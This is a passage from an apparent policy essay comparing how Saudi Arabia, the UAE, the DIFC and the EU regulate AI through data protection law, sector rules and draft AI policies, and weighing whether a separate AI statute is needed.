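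Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a regulator needs people who understand the technology, and SDAIA already employs them. One body can also act faster than two that must first agree on who is responsible. Akhbaar24's *سدايا تفتح التسجيل لمسار حماية البيانات الشخصية* (2026) reported that in October 2026 SDAIA opened a data protection track in its regulatory sandbox, which lets private companies test products using personal data under its direct supervision. A developer can find out there that its product breaks the law before selling it. But SDAIA may later have to investigate a product it helped to test.

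The UAE planned a separate Data Office, which never worked, while SDAIA's committees produced 48 decisions in a year. This is weak support for the defenders, because it mostly shows that a functioning regulator achieves more than one that hardly exists. A functioning regulator with no interest in promoting AI might do better than either, but neither country has tried that. The UAE has now moved closer to the Saudi model by putting data and AI under one authority, led by a minister who wants the country to be an AI hub.

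SDAIA's decisions are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether it is impartial. It could answer much of the objection by publishing them with the companies named. Outsiders would have less reason to suspect favouritism if they could see that it had fined an AI company as heavily as a retailer for a comparable violation.

### Whether companies comply without fines

The case for the UAE law is stronger than its enforcement record suggests, because a law can change what companies do before any regulator acts, partly through contracts. Article 7 requires a controller to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Article 8 requires a processor to follow its contract with the controller. A hotel chain in Sharjah that rents a chatbot can therefore insist that the supplier delete guests' messages and not train its next model on them. If the supplier breaks those terms, the hotel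 chain can sue without the Data Office's help.

Companies also have practical reasons to prepare. Six months is a short time to reorganise years of customer records, so a cautious company may start before the Executive Regulations appear. Morgan Lewis notes that the federal law draws on many of the same principles as the free zones' laws. A group with offices in both the DIFC and Sharjah may find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere.

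All of this works best where each of two businesses could lose something through the other's conduct. The hotel's guest is not a party to the contract with the chatbot supplier, and the hotel and supplier may both prefer to use the guest's messages for training. The accountant in Sharjah is in a worse position. If the company built its own screening software, it has no supplier to sue and no business partner to question it, and the applicant may not know that the software exists.

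The Saudi record also gives some reason to doubt that Emirati companies comply. Companies in Saudi Arabia risked real fines, and the requirement to get consent for marketing is one of the simplest rules in data protection, yet both batches of decisions included marketing without consent. An Emirati company has less reason to honour a request for human review, because review takes staff time and refusing currently carries no fine. Some surely do honour these requests, especially international companies used to similar rules elsewhere. But enforcement records cover only companies caught breaking the rules, and without a working regulator to receive complaints, it is hard to tell how many Emirati companies comply.

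## Whether sector rules fill the gaps or AI needs rules of its own

The accountant in Sharjah lost her rights over automated decisions when she applied for a loan instead of a job, because the UAE law excludes credit data that has its own legislation. According to Premise 3, binding rules for banks, hospitals and free zones fill such gaps.

### Loan decisions

In February 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) issued a guidance note on AI for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. Its strictest expectations concern "high-impact decisions", in which AI materially affects a customer's access to a financial product. These include credit approvals, prices and insurance claims, according to *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Hadef & Partners.

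A bank that followed the note would tell the accountant that a model was involved, explain the result in terms she could understand, and let her ask for a person to review it. It would test the model for bias at least once a year and after any material change. It would also remain responsible for a model it rented and need a contract that let it audit the supplier and switch the system off.

Under the central bank's guidance note, a bank could let a model run without direct human involvement only for low-risk work, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*. For more serious decisions, one option is for the model to make a recommendation that an employee has full authority to approve or reject. Article 18 of the UAE data law doesn't require a reviewer to have that authority, and it doesn't require an explanation or bias tests. The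 note is weaker on opting out, since Al Tamimi & Company's *AI in Insurance* (2026) reports that firms need only consider offering an opt-out and may take into account whether it is practical.

But the note is not legally binding. Pinsent Masons write that customers are "within their rights" to request human review, which seems too strong if the right comes only from guidance. The central bank's Consumer Protection Regulation and its supporting Standards do bind the bank. According to the central bank, they govern business conduct, promote responsible lending and require effective disclosure of risks that may affect a customer's decision. They apply to a loan whether an employee or a model approves it. If the bank refused the accountant a review, she would have to argue that the refusal breached one of these general duties.

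Her position is still better than it was against the logistics company that rejected her CV. Hadef & Partners expects the central bank to consider the note when it assesses the firms it supervises, and a bank has good reason to satisfy its supervisor. The law firm also reads the note as requiring compliance with the UAE data law, but that adds little for a borrower.

Saudi Arabia has almost the opposite arrangement. Its data law covers credit data and requires explicit consent to collect or disclose it. The Saudi Central Bank also has binding consumer protection rules, but these are general rules for financial firms and don't appear to entitle an applicant to human review of a model's decision. A Saudi borrower therefore has more say than one in the UAE over whether a bank uses her credit data, but probably less recourse if it rejects her application.

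### Medical software

The strongest sector rule in either country is probably Saudi Arabia's Law of Medical Devices, Royal Decree M/54 of 2021. A company needs marketing authorisation from the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA) before it sells a medical device in the Kingdom, and software can be a device. SFDA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Enabled Medical Devices* (2023) explains how this works for AI. A broader document on digital health, SFDA (2025), covers AI along with health apps, telemedicine and wearables.

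The consultancy RegDesk calls the AI guidance non-binding, while some legal scholars have treated it as enforceable. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the law itself requires authorisation. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance may not break any rule, but it risks being unable to sell its product.

Medical device law fills the gap that the data laws leave for companies that sell a model outright. If a company sells hospitals a model that looks for tumours in scans, device law applies before the first sale and covers whether the model is safe and works.

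However, whether medical device law covers a product depends on what the product is for. The chatbot that told a user to combine two dangerous medicines is probably not a medical device if its provider offers it as a general assistant. A model that an insurer uses to refuse payment for an operation isn't one either, though it could do a patient as much harm.

The UAE also requires companies to register medical devices before selling them. Its main law on health data, Federal Law 2 of 2019, binds hospitals and clinics and in most cases requires them to keep health data in the country. The law protects patients' records but doesn't mention AI, and a hospital could comply with it fully while relying on a poor diagnostic model.

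Premise 3 is therefore true of medical devices and partly true of banking in the UAE. It is false for the logistics company, which has no regulator comparable to a central bank, and for general chatbots, so the gap includes ordinary uses of AI.

### An AI rule inside a data protection law

The DIFC has gone further than either national government. Its Data Protection Law of 2020 already let people object to solely automated decisions with serious effects and demand a manual review. In September 2023 the DIFC added Regulation 10, which covers personal data processed through "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". The definition includes systems that set some of their own purposes.

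A firm that deploys or operates such a system must give people clear notice when they first use it. The notice must cover the purposes humans have defined, the limits within which the system may define further purposes, the system's output and how the firm uses it, and the effect on people's rights. The design must also follow principles of fairness, transparency, security and accountability.

The rules are much stricter for high-risk processing, which includes extensive automated evaluation of people with legal or similarly serious consequences. A lender's credit-scoring model would usually qualify. A firm may use a system for high-risk processing only if the DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection has established audit and certification requirements and the system meets them. Humans must have defined or approved every purpose of the processing, and the firm must appoint an Autonomous Systems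 Officer, a role similar to a data protection officer's. By contrast, the UAE and Saudi laws let a company write its own impact assessment and proceed.

Requiring certification for high-risk use creates a problem if firms are unsure what to certify, or with whom. Dayanand reports in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules* that the DIFC proposed in June 2026 to clarify the certification duties and define the officer's role. A new Regulation 11 would let the Commissioner recognise outside accreditation and certification schemes. The revised Regulation 10 would put more weight on safe and ethical design. The consultation closed on 18 July 2026.

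Both sides can cite Regulation 10. Defenders of the existing approach can argue that the DIFC controls AI without an AI statute and can revise its rules after a short consultation. Critics can argue that the DIFC already had a modern data law with a right to human review, and still concluded that AI needed specific duties. The critics' argument is stronger, at least against premise 1, but the DIFC example does support the narrower claim that those duties need not be in a separate statute. Regulation 10 applies only to personal data, however, so it would not cover the desalination plant's pumps.

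The DIFC's rules may soon affect many more people. On 29 November 2026 the UAE announced a federal decree-law that lets firms in the financial free zones serve customers on the mainland (Jain, 2026, *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*). One aim is to integrate the zones more closely with the mainland, according to TradeArabia's *UAE issues new decree on financial free zones* (2026).

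If the accountant in Sharjah borrows from a lender in the DIFC, the DIFC's data law should protect her. The federal UAE law excludes DIFC companies wherever their customers live, and the DIFC law covers firms incorporated in the centre wherever they process data. She would then have a working regulator and the protection of Regulation 10, while a neighbour borrowing from a mainland bank would have the central bank's guidance.

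The answer is less clear if the lender opens a branch in Sharjah. The branch is outside the free zone, so the federal law might apply to it, but the company that owns it is still incorporated in the DIFC. Unless the decree-law or later rules settle the question, a customer of the branch may not know where to complain.

### SDAIA's draft policy

Saudi Arabia is considering broader rules. On 3 April 2026 SDAIA opened a month-long consultation on a draft Responsible AI Policy, which would apply to government bodies, companies, non-profit organisations and individuals who develop, use or publish AI applications in the Kingdom. Companies that develop, operate or deploy AI would have to register with SDAIA and renew their certificate every year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026). Large companies and those in high-risk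 sectors would have to comply first.

The draft would sort AI systems into four risk levels: critical, high, limited and low. Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026) explains that high-risk systems would need audits and that companies could earn ethics labels based on how mature their compliance was. Developers could also test systems and have them certified in a regulatory sandbox. Digital Policy Alert adds that organisations would have to monitor their systems continuously and submit periodic safety reports on the high-risk ones, including any incidents and how they responded.

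These duties would cover much of what the data law misses. The published summaries don't limit them to personal data, so the pump controller could count as a high-risk system, and its operator would then have to report failures. A company that sold a model outright would count as a developer. SDAIA also wants to clarify who is responsible for what throughout an AI system's life, according to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Invites Public, Entities to Share Views on Responsible AI Policy Draft*. That is close to what Al Tunaiji wants for the UAE.

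It is doubtful how far the policy would bind anyone. The OECD's *Responsible AI Policy* (2026), an entry in its database of national AI policies, still listed the draft as "proposed or under development" on 8 September 2026. The same entry classes the policy as binding, but describes it as guidance that later regulations and standards are expected to make more enforceable. Although registration would be mandatory, neither the OECD entry nor the summaries by Digital Policy Alert and Access Partnership mention a penalty for failing to register.

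A penalty may be hard to add without legislation. Article 38 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of Governance allows punishment only on the basis of Sharia or a statutory provision. That may not cover every administrative fine, but SDAIA's legal position would be much stronger with a royal decree behind it, as it has under the data law. It could use that law to fine a company for conduct that also misused personal data, but this would not help with the pumps. SDAIA might instead use softer pressure, such as government buyers requiring a registration certificate.

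The National AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, is clearly optional. SDAIA published it in April 2026 and launched it publicly in July, according to Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. It covers harm to individuals, organisations and society, whether or not personal data is involved. Organisations that follow it choose how to treat each risk and monitor the results.

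To score a risk, an organisation rates its likelihood and its impact, each from 1 to 4, then multiplies the two. "Rare" means a chance below 1% a year, and "near-certain" means 50% or more. The highest impact rating is for catastrophes such as threats to public safety. A score of 3 to 6 is a medium risk, 8 to 12 is high, and only 16 is catastrophic.

This scoring produces some odd results. A system with a 40% chance each year of endangering the public scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is rated only as high. One with a 0.9% chance scores 4, the same as an unlikely harm of medium severity. In Gowling WLG's account of the framework's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to draft internal reports, a person checks everything, and all eight identified risks come out as medium. The method helps organisations record their risks, but a regulator that made it compulsory would want to treat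 rare disasters more carefully.

Critics can argue that SDAIA enforces the Saudi data protection law, knows it better than anyone, and still wants the registration, audits and safety reports in the draft policy. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, warned in September 2026 of the risks of letting AI systems make consequential decisions without enough oversight and controls, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. This is fairly good evidence against premise 1, but it isn't conclusive. SDAIA also promotes AI, and the OECD entry lists higher adoption among the policy's expected results, so SDAIA may want registration partly to find out who is using AI.

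Defenders can answer that SDAIA is filling the gaps under powers it already has. A Cabinet resolution made it the country's main authority for data and AI, and in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an SDAIA adviser counted more than 12 tools for governing AI. But one of those tools, the risk framework, is voluntary. The defenders' answer would be much stronger if SDAIA adopted the policy and showed that it could penalise a company for ignoring it, but the policy is still a proposal and premise 3 is about binding rules.

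### What the European Union did

The European Union is the obvious comparison because it adopted a separate AI Act in 2024 despite already having a stricter data law. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects. Even when it allows them based on a contract or explicit consent, people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The AI Act adds duties for developers as well as users of high-risk systems.

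The EU's decision to add an AI Act to the GDPR counts against the claim that Gulf data protection laws already bind AI enough. The GDPR has stronger rights and far larger fines than the Saudi and Emirati laws, so if it left enough of a gap to justify an AI Act, they presumably leave a larger one. However, the EU could have been wrong about the need, and its politics differ from the Gulf's.

The EU then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software and credit scoring. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An accountant rejected by software in Paris this month therefore still relies mainly on data protection law, which is close to the arrangement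 the defenders favour.

She has a better data law to rely on, though. The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also banned AI "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026. The delay is a reason to doubt that a country can bring a large AI statute into force quickly. It is weaker evidence that the statute is unnecessary, because the EU did not repeal the duties.

### Cost, speed and overlap

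Premise 4 is partly a claim about cost. Registration, audits and testing take money that a start-up in Sharjah may not have, and both governments want to attract AI companies, so a badly designed statute could do real damage. But these duties cost money whether or not a statute imposes them. SDAIA's draft policy would require companies to register annually without any statute, and the DIFC already requires certification for high-risk systems. A short statute that covered only dangerous uses might cost most companies less than either.

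A better objection to an AI statute is that AI changes faster than legislatures usually act. Saudi Arabia had to rewrite its data law before it took effect. The usual remedy is to put the main duties in a statute and leave the details to a regulator, which can amend them faster. The DIFC does this well, but the UAE did it badly with its federal data law, which is still incomplete. An AI statute that also depended on further regulations could leave Emiratis with a second incomplete law and give the new federal authority even more to do. Finishing the data law looks more urgent for the UAE.

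Companies also worry about overlap. A bank in Riyadh might have to assess the same credit model for its data protection regulator, its central bank and a new AI regulator, and the three could disagree. Lawmakers could avoid most of this by letting one assessment satisfy all three regulators, or by exempting systems that another regulator already checks, such as authorised medical devices. The objection is much weaker where there are no existing checks to overlap with, as when a developer sells a hiring model outright or an Emirati ministry uses it.
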